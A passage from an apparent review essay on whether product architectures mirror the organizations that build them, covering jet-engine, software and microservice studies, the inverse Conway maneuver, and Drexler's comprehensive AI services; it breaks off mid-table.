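Partial mirroring, in which firms divide work by module but keep broader knowledge, is a remedy for both the trap and premature modularization. In 2001, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt described firms that "know more than they make" in industries such as aircraft engines, where many firms contribute to one complex product. The work mostly followed the modules, but the firm responsible for the whole product needed expertise in technologies it did not produce so that it could actively coordinate its suppliers.

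Brusoni and his colleagues thought this knowledge was most useful when some components improve faster than others. For example, if batteries become much cheaper while docks stay the same, a lock on the bicycle itself may become the better design. An operator that buys its locks from a supplier and employs nobody who understands them would probably learn this only after a competitor had switched. An operator that still has a lock engineer could see the opportunity in time, or tell the supplier which specifications are likely to cause trouble.

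The extra knowledge must include how components interact. Ford's engineers knew a lot about individual components, but one of them doubted that the company could design a module, because this requires a deep understanding of every interface. Leo (2019) argues in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* that a firm needs both standard interfaces and access to knowledge of how components interact to gain the organizational benefits of modularity.

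This knowledge is expensive. Ford had its own engineers check the work of Visteon's, and a Visteon engineer complained that the duplication wiped out the savings that modules were supposed to bring. MacDuffie thinks some overlap was probably necessary while the firms were still learning. If so, Ford's plan relied on savings from reduced coordination at the stage when the work required more of it.

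Besides the studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review, Leitner mentions two later ones that found partial mirroring among makers of electric vehicles, where the architecture of the car is changing. The results on air conditioners suggest that close contact with the supplier brings less benefit when a component is stable and has a simple interface, so the extra expertise may not be worth its cost. But a firm has to decide which experts to keep before it knows which components will change.

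## What happens when connected teams do not communicate

The people who build interdependent components do not always talk to each other. They may not know about the dependency, or they may assume a written specification covers it. Researchers have looked for these communication gaps, and the problems they cause, in the development of a jet engine and in the archives of software projects.

### A jet engine with 54 components

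Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, studied the PW4098, a large aircraft engine that Pratt & Whitney derived from an earlier model. The engine has 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine. Each component had its own design team, and the firm grouped the teams by system, so the organization chart matched the engine's official structure. Six other teams had no hardware and made sure the engine worked as a whole. The researchers left these six out of the comparison because they talked to almost everyone.

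Experts on the engine told the researchers which components needed which others to function. For example, a component might limit another's shape or pass heat or vibration to it. The experts rated how critical each dependency was in five respects, and the researchers used the combined ratings to class it as strong or weak. The researchers separately asked team members which other teams they had gone to for technical information. Each of the 54 teams could ask any of the other 53, which gives 2,862 ordered pairs.

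| Dependency between the components | Team asked for information | Team did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Weak | 169 | 150 | 319 |
| None known | 74 | 2,219 | 2,293 |

The teams were in direct contact about 349 of the 569 known dependencies (61%). If they had chosen at random whom to ask, their contacts would have matched only about 84 dependencies, so mirroring was strong at the level of individual links. But they had no direct contact about the other 220 (39%), and 74 of their 423 contacts (17%) matched no known dependency.

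Teams had no contact over 47% of weak dependencies, compared with 28% of strong ones. Boundaries between systems also mattered, with contact missing for 52% of the dependencies that crossed them. For these dependencies, Sosa and colleagues found no good evidence that teams paid more attention to strong ones than to weak ones. Engineers later confirmed that they had mistaken many strong cross-boundary dependencies for weak ones, so nobody had planned how to handle them.

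Teams seldom contacted another group, but when they did, they usually had a technical reason. Teams in the same group talked a lot, and their components had many dependencies, so many of those dependencies would have coincided with contact even if the two were unrelated. Once the researchers allowed for this, the association between dependency and contact was stronger across group boundaries than within them.

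Because the groups matched the systems, the study cannot show which kind of boundary led teams to miss dependencies. Two teams may have missed one because they belonged to different groups, or because the engine's division into systems made everyone think of their components as separate. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study a firm whose groups cut across the systems.

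Some of the 220 gaps were probably harmless. Within a group, a team could often learn about another team's change from a third team that dealt with both. The engine was also based on an older one, so many of the interfaces between parts were not supposed to change.

Some of the 74 unexpected contacts were valuable. Many of those between different systems concerned dependencies that the experts had not identified. Teams used their experience with earlier engines to look for heat or loads that might pass from one part to another, and they found some of these before testing revealed them. In a strict count, these contacts are evidence against the mirroring hypothesis, but the teams were right to talk because the list of dependencies was incomplete.

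### What the gaps cost

When teams missed a weak dependency across a boundary, the affected parts typically performed slightly worse or wore out slightly sooner. Even this can be expensive in an engine that stays in service for 25 to 30 years.

Two missed strong dependencies caused major setbacks. One led to excessive loads during early tests, which damaged parts so badly that engineers needed special procedures to take the engine apart. They then had to redesign the parts and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody noticed until the first engines had entered service. It cost much more to fix because it affected engines already in production. In both cases, the two teams involved worked on different systems.

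These cases show how expensive a gap can be, but not how likely that is. The researchers did not trace the outcome of each of the 70 strong dependencies where the teams had no direct contact, and most may have caused no trouble.

Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such problems with a requirements document that the teams were supposed to update regularly. This sometimes worked. A turbine team realized that a test of the fan would send high loads through the whole engine, and arranged to meet a fan team. In two other cases, teams followed the stated requirements and saw no reason to meet. They missed loads that the document did not mention, which led to problems later. A specification can replace a conversation only for dependencies its writers know about. For the next engine, the firm set up teams to deal with specific effects that cross many systems, such as the loads when a fan blade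 breaks off.

### Congruence and the speed of software work

Software archives contain thousands of finished tasks, so researchers can check whether gaps in coordination usually do harm. Cataldo and Herbsleb did this for the data-storage and car-software projects described earlier. For each request to fix or add something, they calculated congruence, the share of required coordination that took place, and compared it with how many days developers spent on the request.

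Requests with higher congruence took less time in both projects, whether coordination meant belonging to the same team or working at the same site. In the storage project, this was also true when coordination meant commenting on the same request or discussing it in chat. The comparison controlled for the number of files changed, the developers' experience, their teams' workload and whether they worked at several sites. Each form of congruence had a fairly small effect, but together they were the second most important factor in shortening the work in the storage project and the third most important in the car project, behind experience.

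The researchers also looked at which files developers later had to change to repair defects. In the storage project, the estimated probability of a defect was 18.6% lower for files with the highest observed congruence, measured by team membership, than for files with the lowest. In the car project it was only 7.6% lower, even though congruence there ranged from almost 0 to almost 90%.

The pattern of dependencies made a much larger difference. Some files change together with files that also change with each other. The estimated probability of a defect was lower for the most clustered files than for the least clustered, by about 72% in the storage project and 90% in the car project. If these associations reflect causes, a better division of the code would prevent more defects than a better match between the code and the teams.

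These results may not show cause and effect. A difficult problem takes longer to solve and may also draw in people from several teams, which lowers congruence. Counting the changed files is only a rough way to allow for difficulty, since a change to one file can take an hour or a month.

In the storage project, 18 of the 114 developers made half of all the changes. Over time, their work crossed team boundaries more often, and they became good at reaching the right people through chat and comments, while the other developers never reached high congruence in these channels. Coordinating well may have made these 18 more productive, or they may have been experienced people who did more of the work and knew whom to ask.

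### Successful builds without communication

Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011), in *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?*, expected congruence to help in another commercial project, IBM's Rational Team Concert, which had 151 developers at seven sites. They studied builds, which combine the developers' separate changes into a working program. A build can fail because one developer's change breaks something another developer's code relies on, so builds seem a good place to look for the effects of poor coordination.

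Builds with higher congruence succeeded more often only for certain types of build, and in some situations they succeeded less often. Many builds succeeded with a congruence of zero, meaning that none of the pairs who needed to coordinate had a recorded contact. The gaps in coordination were even larger in successful builds than in failed ones. Giving every pair equal weight does not alone explain these results, because Kwan and colleagues also tried a weighted measure.

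One possible reason is that people communicate when problems arise, as Kwan (2011) observes in *The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model*, which discusses the same project. Suppose the bicycle scheme's app and dock programmers each make a routine change. If all goes well, neither writes to the other, and the archive shows a successful build with no coordination. If the lock stops responding, they exchange twenty messages, and the archive shows a failed build with close coordination. The messages may still have helped, but a researcher who compares the two builds would conclude that they did harm.

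It is also unclear what communication does for people whose work is unrelated. Cataldo and Herbsleb mention a study of open-source projects in which such communication did not affect how quickly developers fixed defects. On the jet engine, contact between teams with no known dependency was often useful, perhaps because they had found real dependencies that were missing from the experts' list. Many of the open-source developers may have just been chatting.

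### Who edited what in Windows Vista

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, asked whether Microsoft's organization chart could predict which parts of its operating system Windows Vista would fail. They studied 3,404 binaries, which are files of compiled code, built from more than 50 million lines of source code. They calculated eight measures for each binary from its edit history and records of who reported to whom. They explain the measures with an invented binary at a company of 100 people divided into three organizations.

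| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Current employees who edited the binary | 32 |
| Former employees who edited it | 0 |
| Number of edits | 250 |
| Level of the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits | 2 levels below the head of an organization |
| Share of that organization who report to this manager | 7 of 30, or 23% |
| Share of edits made by the organization that owns the binary | 200 of 250, or 80% |
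| Share of the editing engineers who report to this manager | 5 of 32, or 16% |
| Organizations that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 |

The idea is that a binary is safer when a small, close group does most of the work on it. In the example, 32 people edited the binary, but one manager's staff made 190 of the 250 edits, so it has a clear owner. It would have no clear owner if the edits were spread evenly over three organizations.

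The researchers used these measures to build a statistical model that predicted which binaries were failure-prone, meaning they had more than a certain number of failures in the first six months after release. They also built similar models from five kinds of information about the software itself. A model's precision is the share of the binaries it flags that are failure-prone, and its recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that it flags.

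| Information used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

For every 1,000 failure-prone binaries, the organizational model would miss 160 and wrongly flag about 134 sound ones. The churn model, the next best overall, would miss 201 and wrongly flag about 218. To check that the result did not depend on a lucky sample, Nagappan and colleagues also built the organizational model from a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. Over 50 such splits, precision averaged 87% and recall 84%.

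This study did not test whether the architecture copied the organization, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for Conway's law. Its eight measures describe how the edits to one binary are spread over the organization chart. They don't cover which binaries depend on each other, or whether the people who build dependent binaries communicate. The bicycle scheme's billing binary would score very well if one small team wrote all of it, even if it depended heavily on the docks and that team had never met the dock team.

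Some of the eight measures also have little to do with organizational structure. The number of edits appears in the churn model too, and a binary can have many editors simply because it is large or difficult. All eight measures contributed to the predictions, but the paper does not report how well the measures based on reporting lines predict failures on their own. The study is good evidence that records of who did the work help to predict failures, but weaker evidence that changing the organization chart would prevent them.

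A second study of Vista, *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird and colleagues, 2009), examined distance instead of reporting lines. It compared binaries whose developers worked at one site with binaries whose developers were spread over several. The difference in failures after release was negligible, and it was even smaller after adjusting for the number of developers. All the developers worked for Microsoft, and Bird and colleagues suggest that the company's way of working may have reduced the usual problems of distance. In the storage project, too, working at the same site had no clear relation to defects, although in the car project it did.

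### No effect in 25 open-source projects

Mauerer and colleagues ran a much larger test on the 25 open-source projects described earlier. They tested whether files had fewer bugs, or needed less rewriting, when more of the developers who worked on them had been in contact with each other.

The study found no meaningful relation between congruence and bugs. The length of a file and the number of developers who worked on it were consistently associated with bugs, but congruence usually accounted for less than 10% of the combined weight of all the factors in the model, and often for less than 5%. Congruence could also be associated with fewer bugs in one three-month window and more in the next.

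The researchers found no substantial effect with any of the measures or time lags they tried. They identified dependencies from links in the code, from files that changed together and from similar wording in programmers' comments. They measured communication from email alone and from email combined with issue trackers. They also compared congruence in one time window with bugs in the next, in case the benefits took time to appear, and bugs in one window with congruence in the next, in case bugs led people to talk.

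They concluded that managers of large projects who want to reduce bugs and rewriting should not spend too much time improving communication structures. They thought the money would be better spent on, for example, testing and better knowledge of tools. They also thought it mattered little in practice whether Conway's law was true.

### Why the studies disagree

Mauerer and colleagues argue that their results and those of Cataldo and Herbsleb differ mainly in interpretation. In one of the earlier analyses of the speed of work, the coefficient was −0.05 for congruence within teams and −0.4 for a request's priority. A manager can raise the priority with a click, whereas reorganizing the teams takes a lot of work. They therefore consider the effect of congruence too small to be worth pursuing, even if it is real.

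The effect is small, but priority is a poor comparison. Raising one request's priority speeds it up partly by making others wait, and if every request's priority were raised, none would finish sooner. Better coordination could in principle speed up all of them, so even a small effect might be worth having in a project with thousands of requests, depending on what it takes to achieve.

The work setting could explain part of the disagreement. Open-source developers work in public and can see each other's changes, so they may need fewer conversations than engineers at a firm. But setting cannot explain all of it, because the IBM project was commercial and its results were mixed too. The open-source projects were neither unusually tangled nor unusually modular, and Mauerer and colleagues suggest that communication might matter more in a very tangled program, where developers cannot work independently.

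Congruence may also have varied too little from file to file for an effect to be detectable. In HBase, for example, at least half of the files had the worst possible score.

How the researchers recorded communication probably matters more. In the storage project, a conversation counted only if it concerned the request in question, which three people checked by reading the chat logs. In the open-source study, two developers counted as having communicated if they had exchanged messages in the same three months, whatever the subject, so a pair who had discussed only the project's logo would count as having coordinated their code. Errors of this kind tend to hide a real relation, and a larger sample does not remove them.

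The studies of firms have the opposite problem when they count team membership or a shared site as coordination. Besides talking to each other, teammates share a manager, priorities and often a specialty. If tasks within one team finish sooner, any of these could be the reason.

The studies also measured different outcomes: the time to finish a task, the success of a build, failures after release, the number of bugs and the amount of rewriting. A team might work faster without making fewer mistakes, for example because its members spend less time looking for the right person to ask. This would fit the storage and car projects, where congruence was related to speed in both projects and under both measures, but less consistently to defects.

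Counting bugs also gives a spelling mistake in a menu the same weight as a fault that destroys data. On the jet engine, two gaps caused major setbacks while many others did little or no harm. If gaps in software are similar, a few of them could cause most of the damage while hardly changing the average number of bugs per file. The null result is therefore good evidence that more contact between developers does not generally reduce bugs in large open-source projects, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular missing conversation can be disastrous.

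Conway's concern was that an organization might never consider a better design, and none of these outcomes measures that. The bicycle scheme's docks and billing software could work as specified, build without errors and have no reported bugs, yet still lack a refund for jammed locks. The missing refund would not appear in any of the archives, because nobody had asked for it.

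## How architectures come to differ from the organizations that build them

If the bicycle scheme's code were public, a programmer who lost money to a jammed lock could add the missing refund herself. She could read the docks' code, find where it records the jam, and write a link to billing without meeting anyone from either team. She would learn what she needed from the code, without the communication path between the two teams that Conway assumed such a link needs.

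Designs can also differ from organizations on purpose. Some close-knit teams have built modular products, and some firms have reorganized their teams to try to get a different design.

### Coordination through shared code

Colfer and Baldwin use the term stigmergy for coordination through the thing people are working on. Social insects do this, as when an ant follows a scent trail left by other ants and strengthens it for the next one. In software, a developer reads the current code, changes it, runs the tests and submits the result. The next developer starts from the changed code and may never find out who changed it.

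This works only if developers can see and understand the code. Tests must be quick and easy to run, so that people notice a mistake before others build on it. Changes must be reversible, which is why developers use tools that keep every earlier version of the code. Developers also shouldn't need to predict what others are about to do.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose the dock engineers are replacing the message that releases a lock. The app programmers can read the new message in the shared code if they can wait until it is there, but if they have to write the matching code at the same time, they must guess the message or ask about it. Shared code can therefore replace conversation when people can take turns, but it helps much less when two parts have to change together.

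Physical products meet these conditions less often. When excessive loads damaged the PW4098 engine, Pratt & Whitney had to rebuild its test engines, whereas a programmer can undo a change in seconds. Simulations and 3-D printing reduce this difference somewhat.

A series of programming contests came close to the pure form of this kind of coordination. Gulley (2004), in *In Praise of Tweaking*, describes how MathWorks, the company that develops the programming language MATLAB, ran them about twice a year. Each lasted roughly a week and posed one hard problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A computer scored every entry at once by a formula of this kind, in which a lower score is better:

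$$\text{score} = k_1 d + k_2 e^{k_3 t}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the trip, $t$ is the computing time, and the organizers chose the constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ for each contest. Unusually, the rules allowed anyone to see every entry, copy it, change it and submit it under their own name. A contestant who knew a faster way to write one line could take the lead without understanding the rest of the program.

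In a contest about the shapes of molecules, 977 entries ran successfully and 90 of them held the lead at some point. A new leader often differed from the previous one by only a single line of code. Long runs of small changes alternated with rare new approaches, which other contestants immediately began to improve. Gulley calls the winning entries "the tangled effort of dozens of people".

The contests met all the conditions. The code was public, scoring was automatic, and a bad change did no harm because the earlier entries were still available. If two people improved the same leading entry, neither had to anticipate the other's changes, because whoever was slower could copy the new leading entry and try again.

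Most software projects, though, don't have a single score that programmers can use to judge whether a feature, such as a refund for jammed locks, is worth adding. Gulley also thought the contests worked partly because they had no valuable prizes, and that cash could easily have damaged an effort that depended on reputation. The contests therefore show that people without lasting ties can build a highly interdependent program, but under unusually favorable rules.

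Colfer and Baldwin cite a 2006 study of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, in which Spinellis found that developers in different parts of the world contributed to the same module on the same day. This shows that a module doesn't need a team at one site. It is weaker evidence that the developers coordinated through the code, because their changes may have been unrelated or they may have exchanged messages. In GNU, another project in Colfer and Baldwin's review, scattered contributors often worked together in real time, using mailing lists and instant messaging.

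### Core files and core developers

Some parts of a program are too interdependent for strangers to change safely, so open-source projects often leave these to their core developers. Most other participants make small, local changes.

A project can have core developers and core files without any match between the two, so core developers do not necessarily work mainly on the core files. Suppose a project has received 1,000 changes, of which five core developers made 800 and everybody else made 200. The core files received 400 of the changes. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

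| | Changes to core files | Changes to other files |
|---|---|---|
| **No match:** core developers | 320 | 480 |
| **No match:** everybody else | 80 | 120 |
| **Match:** core developers | 390 | 410 |
| **Match:** everybody else | 10 | 190 |

In the first case, the core developers made 80% of the changes to the core files and 80% of the changes to the other files, so they had no particular tendency to work on the core. In the second case, they made almost 98% of the changes to the core files and only 68% of the changes to the others.

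No study in Colfer and Baldwin's review made this comparison. The nearest evidence concerns links between whole projects. *One Microservice per Developer* (Amoroso d'Aragona, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Blincoe and colleagues of GitHub projects that depend on each other. The social behavior of the projects' owners aligned well with these dependencies, but that of ordinary contributors did not. If the same is true within projects, mirroring might be common among core developers and rare among other contributors.

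Even a clear match between core developers and core files would not show which came first. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that the core files may attract core developers because the hardest problems arise there. But developers who know the whole program may feel free to connect its parts, and so create the core themselves.

A small core may explain how open-source programs can be modular without strict information hiding. Anyone can read every module in an open project, and three studies in the review found neither strict divisions in the code nor groups of people that matched particular modules. But if the core is small, most changes outside it don't spread far, so a newcomer can work on one part without understanding the others.

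### Modular products from close-knit teams

Modular designs tend to decay within a firm. Suppose the bicycle app is meant to get the time of each ride through an agreed interface with the docks. An app programmer who sits next to a dock engineer can ask where the docks store these times and have the app read them directly. This saves a day's work but creates a dependency that nobody planned. According to Colfer and Baldwin, modules that exist in theory very commonly collapse into one large interconnected system because colleagues talk, share a site and are willing to help each other.

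They nevertheless found four cases in which a close-knit team inside a firm built a modular product:

- Black and Decker created a set of standard components from which it could make a wide range of power tools.
- Sony designed the Walkman, its portable music player, as a platform it could reconfigure to offer many versions at low cost.
- A team of software developers, threatened with a dispute over a license, isolated the affected code from the rest of their platform.
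- A team at Netscape carried out the redesign that, as *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* found, made the Mozilla browser more modular than Linux.

Netscape's team kept the browser's functions but changed how its parts depended on each other. Removing dependencies between groups of files can lower propagation cost sharply, even if every file remains. In the version of Mozilla described earlier, the 561 core files alone fill 561², or about 315,000, cells of the visibility matrix. If designers split such a core into two equal halves with no dependencies between them, the halves would fill about 157,000 cells.

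Each team had to work against its habits in a different way. Black and Decker's departments first had to talk more than usual, because standard components required several of them to work together intensively. The developers with the license problem had to treat part of their own platform almost as if it belonged to somebody else. Netscape's programmers, who had been able to ask each other about confusing code, now had to write for volunteers they might never meet. In all these cases, the product would have stayed modular only if people kept to the agreed interfaces even when it was quicker to talk to a colleague.

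Colfer and Baldwin say these cases contradict Conway's prediction. The cases do contradict the claim that designs copy organizations, but not the weaker claim that communication only limits designs, since a team need not use every communication path it has. The weaker claim rules out the opposite case, in which people with few ties build a tightly connected product. Gulley's contests are much closer to that opposite case, so they challenge Conway more seriously.

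The four cases also don't show how often such efforts succeed. Ford's attempt to divide a car into modules failed, and firms probably have less reason to publicize a failed redesign than a successful one.

### The inverse Conway maneuver

The teams at Netscape and Black & Decker changed the design directly. In the inverse Conway maneuver, managers decide what architecture they want, then arrange the teams so that their communication will favor it.

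In a podcast by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, Birgitta Böckeler credits the idea to a 2010 article by Jonny LeRoy and Matt Simons. The consultants Martin Fowler and James Lewis helped popularize it through a 2014 article on microservices, small single-purpose programs that developers can update separately. In January 2015, Thoughtworks rated the idea "Trial" in its guide to new techniques, under the entry *Inverse Conway Maneuver*. The idea is older than this name, since Conway himself had recommended organizing design work around the need for communication.

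Fowler contrasts the maneuver with the approach of a friend who was the architect of a large program with six teams in different cities. The friend first decided that the software would have six major subsystems, though he had no idea yet what they would be. He fitted the design to the organization, whereas the maneuver would have meant changing the teams.

Managers often use it to undo a division by technical specialty. Lewis recalls firms with separate teams for web pages, data services and databases. Adding one field to a web form required work from all three, and one client was told it would take three to six months. Managers usually fix this by putting all these specialists in one team that looks after a business task, such as selling made-to-measure window blinds. Lewis argues that such tasks make good boundaries because they are stable. A shop still sells blinds if it starts asking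 for photographs of the windows instead of sending someone to measure them.

This reorganization can speed up work without changing the architecture. A team that owns the web page, the data service and the database can add the field quickly, even though the three parts depend on each other as before. Faster work is therefore poor evidence that the design now copies the new teams.

The best-known guide to the maneuver is *Team Topologies*, a book by Matthew Skelton and Manuel Pais. The book proposes four types of team, according to the summary in *Harmonizing DevOps Taxonomies* (2023). Stream-aligned teams do most of the work, and each has the skills to complete one stream of work with as few handoffs as possible. The other three types support them. Platform teams provide shared internal tools, enabling teams help others learn missing skills, and the fourth type handles especially complicated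 components. This division is meant to limit how much each team has to understand and how many people it has to deal with.

*Conway's Law Critical for Efficient Team Design in Tech*, an extract from the book presented by its publisher, offers "no guarantee" that the maneuver will lead an organization to the design its managers want, only a better chance. Managers also have to know which design they want. If they organize teams around a mistaken first concept, the new communication paths will make the mistake harder to correct, as Conway warned. Böckeler and Fowler therefore recommend adjusting teams and architecture repeatedly as people learn which boundaries work.

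Existing software can also be too rigid for a reorganization to change. Verraes describes a client whose founders had agreed that the engineers would not need to understand the complicated regulations in its field. The engineers built general tools for making forms and rules, and regulatory experts used these tools to create features for customers. Features that suited the tools were quick to make, but all others needed the engineers, who often took shortcuts that made later changes harder. Verraes thought that, after a few years, rearranging the teams could no longer fix the software. He recommends reorganizing when software is new or flexible and working on the design itself when it is rigid.

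### Reports and measurements

Much of the support for the maneuver comes from people who have used it. For example, *Pulling an Inverse Conway Maneuver at Netflix* (2023) describes the tools Netflix engineers used to monitor their systems around 2020. Three teams maintained about 20 separate apps, including one for metrics, one for logs and alerts, and one for dashboards. This fits Conway's law, but an account of one firm can't show what would have happened to the apps without a reorganization.

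Practitioners also sometimes infer more from research than it supports. In the Thoughtworks podcast, Lewis suggests that a test of the mirroring hypothesis that included Linux showed individuals working on individual parts. He seems to mean the matched-pair study by MacCormack and colleagues, which found that Linux was more modular than its commercial counterparts but did not measure who built which part.

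*Organisational Structure Patterns in Agile Teams* (Tamburri, Kazman and Fahimi, 2020) presents more systematic evidence from 30 software organizations in nine large companies. All said they had recently adopted agile methods, which favor small teams and frequent changes of plan. The researchers found seven recurring types of organization. The most common, an informal network of close-knit groups, accounted for over 37% of the sample and had the most reported problems with architecture. The researchers also counted how many organizational characteristics, such as cohesion or formal rules, each organization clearly showed. Organizations that showed more of them tended to report fewer problems.

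This does not show that reorganizing teams improves software. The problem-prone type appeared only in organizations up to a year old, and a new organization may have more problems because its people are still learning or because it took over bad software. To measure the effect of the maneuver, researchers would need to track the dependencies in the code before and after a reorganization and compare them with those at similar firms that kept their old teams.

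### Whether each service has its own team

Microservices should be a good place to look for mirroring, because their boundaries are easy to identify and many practitioners recommend giving each service to one team. That team can then change the service without coordinating with others. *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (2026) traces the advice to Amazon's "two-pizza teams" of the early 2000s, which were meant to be small enough to share two pizzas. Some practitioners let a team own several services, while others recommend exactly one unless the team can show a need for more.

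Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues examined who had changed which service in 38 open-source projects with 379 services in total. All but two projects had a developer who had worked on more than one service. In 26 of the 38, at least one person had worked on every service. In eShopOnContainers, for example, one contributor had worked on all 17.

Developers might have moved from one service to the next without going back, so the researchers also counted how often each developer returned to a service after working on another. In 53% of the projects the median was zero, meaning the typical developer never returned. In 13% it was more than ten. So in about half of the projects, a minority of busy developers did most of the switching between services.

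The study tested a stricter rule than most practitioners recommend. If one team owns both the docks and billing services, each service still has only one team, but a programmer on that team may work on both. The researchers had no information about teams and treated each person as belonging to one team. They also say that no company assigned developers to any of the projects. Volunteers choose their own tasks, so they have less reason than a firm's employees to keep to one service.

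Li, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Organizational Decoupling in Microservices Through Key Developer Allocation*, studied one project more closely. ARC, published by the software firm SourceFuse, has 16 services. The researchers measured how strongly each developer $D$ tied each pair of services, $A$ and $B$, together:

$$OC(D,A,B) = \frac{2ab}{a+b} \times \frac{k}{2(n-1)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of code the developer changed in the two services, $n$ is the number of changes the developer submitted to them, and $k$ is the number of times the developer switched between them. Suppose a developer submits four changes, totaling 100 lines in the docks service and 300 in billing. The first factor is 150. If she alternates between the services, she switches three times, so the second factor is one half and the coupling is 75. If she finishes the docks service before starting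 on billing, she switches once and the coupling is 25.

Key developers caused almost 98% of the coupling over the life of the project, and two other people caused the rest. The researchers identified key developers partly by how much of the code they worked on and how many groups they connected, which makes the high share less surprising. In the year to November 2024, five of the twelve active developers caused all the coupling.

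Coupling had also fallen sharply, and that year accounted for only about 1% of the total since 2020. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the project was becoming better organized. But the measure rises with the amount of code people change, and young projects often add code in large pieces. A shift to smaller changes might therefore explain part of the fall, even if people still moved between services just as often.

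Li and colleagues say that firms widely recommend one service per team but do not commonly practice it. Their data can't show how common the practice is, because they come from one project and again concern individuals rather than teams. The two studies also overlap, since the earlier one included the same project and found eight people who had worked on all its services. They show that separate services often share developers in open-source projects, but not how often firms follow the advice.

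In the 2026 overview, engineers at the software company Atlassian say that microservices gave them more autonomy, but the company also warns that services can multiply across teams without control. *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025) observes that large systems can have hundreds of services, which often makes it unclear who owns each one. A service with no known owner may have a clear boundary in the code but not in the organization.

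Clear boundaries can also discourage people from helping each other. *InnerSource Circumplex Model* (2025), a study of collaboration at Japanese companies, describes developers who had casually edited neighboring teams' code while it was in one shared repository. When the company moved to microservices, it divided the code among several repositories, which made contributing to another team's work more cumbersome.

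## Whether AI services divide by function or by developer

Many early discussions of advanced AI assumed a single agent that would pursue its own goals and could do anything a person can. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services, in which many AI systems would each perform particular tasks. Together they would cover almost everything people want done, including developing new services. Drexler expected the division between them to follow the natural structure of the tasks.

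In this proposal, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. LessWrong's short reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* adds that the results, resources and time are all bounded. Drexler's main example is translation. The task is finished once the client has the translated text, so making plans for next year doesn't help the system complete it. The system may need to know a lot about history or chemistry to translate well, but developers who optimize it for both quality and cost will tend to remove any work that doesn't improve the translation.

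This limits what a service does but does not determine where one service should end and the next begin. For example, translating a contract and explaining its legal risks could be one bounded task or two.

Drexler separated the development of a service from its use. Developers define its function, then design, test and release it, and upgrade it using data from many copies. The developer of a self-driving car, for example, can train the next version on the experience of the whole fleet. Over time, AI services would do more of this development work. Developers would build broad abilities by combining narrower components. A car that talks to its passengers would need components for vision, planning, speech recognition and working out what the passengers mean.

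The proposal assumes that most tasks are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Drexler argued, for example, that organic chemistry and customer relations are so unrelated that merging the daily work would bring little benefit. He cited human organizations, which achieve more than any individual by dividing work among specialists. This analogy applies only partly to machines. People specialize partly because they learn slowly and cannot copy each other's skills, whereas Drexler points out that a trained system's skills can spread as a software download.

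Drexler also had some evidence from machines. In a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, one component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks of the same design. During training, these networks came to specialize in different aspects of grammar and meaning. Nobody had assigned the specialties, so they can't have copied a division between teams. But he calls them "peculiar", and there is no reason to expect them to match the tasks a firm would sell separately.

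### Objections based on general models

In 2019, Drexler could cite separate networks for recognizing faces, playing Go, translating languages and predicting the properties of molecules. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubted that such divisions would last. Shah argued that deep learning systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, tend to work better than systems whose structure people designed, and had already done so in computer vision and language processing. Shah still expected services to come first, because structured approaches are usually available sooner and need less computing power. If that is right, some boundaries between AI components reflect the limits of current methods and will disappear as those methods improve.

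Barnett (2023) objected in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that training a separate model for each task made sense while training was cheap, but became wasteful once good performance required around 10^25 calculations. Developers instead train one foundation model on broad data, then adapt it to many tasks with a little extra training.

If a foundation model costs 100 units to train and 1 unit to adapt to each task, covering 20 tasks costs 120 units. Twenty separate models would be cheaper only if each cost less than 6 units. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks that need broad knowledge, and weaker for tasks like reading license plates, where a small model may be enough.

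Drexler accepted part of this in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), where he wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems, but that a single general technology now provided services as distinct as translation, medical question answering and writing code. He added that general models make specialization easier, since developers can adapt them through instructions or further training. On this view, many of the boundaries he expected still exist, but they lie in how developers adapt and use a model.

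In 2019, a boundary between a translation system and a code-writing system would have looked like a division by function. It now seems to have come at least partly from the methods available then. But Drexler also wrote in his 2023 update that adapting a general model to one task can improve its performance, lower its cost and make it more reliable, so some division of labor remains useful.

### Four places where a boundary can lie

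Suppose the operator of the bicycle scheme buys three AI services. One answers riders' questions, one decides on refunds and one schedules repairs. They could be separate in four different ways:

- **Trained model.** Each service could use its own network, or all three could use the same one.
- **Product or programming interface.** The operator could buy the services separately, or its software could call all three through one set of commands.
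- **Connected tool.** A model can call other programs, for instance to look up a ride or book a mechanic, and different vendors may supply these.
- **Permissions and data.** The refund service might be allowed to read payment records that the repair service cannot see.

Services can be separate in one respect without being separate in another. All three services could use the same model and still have separate prices, tools and permissions.

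The mirroring hypothesis makes a different prediction for each place. These predictions are inferred from studies of engines, cars and ordinary software, whose parts were designed by people.

| Place | What mirroring predicts | Sign that a boundary is only organizational |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | People who train one model have close ties, and people who train different models have few | Two firms train separate models for the same tasks |
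| Product or programming interface | Product teams talk most where a change to one product would affect another | Users have to copy information between products that handle parts of one task |
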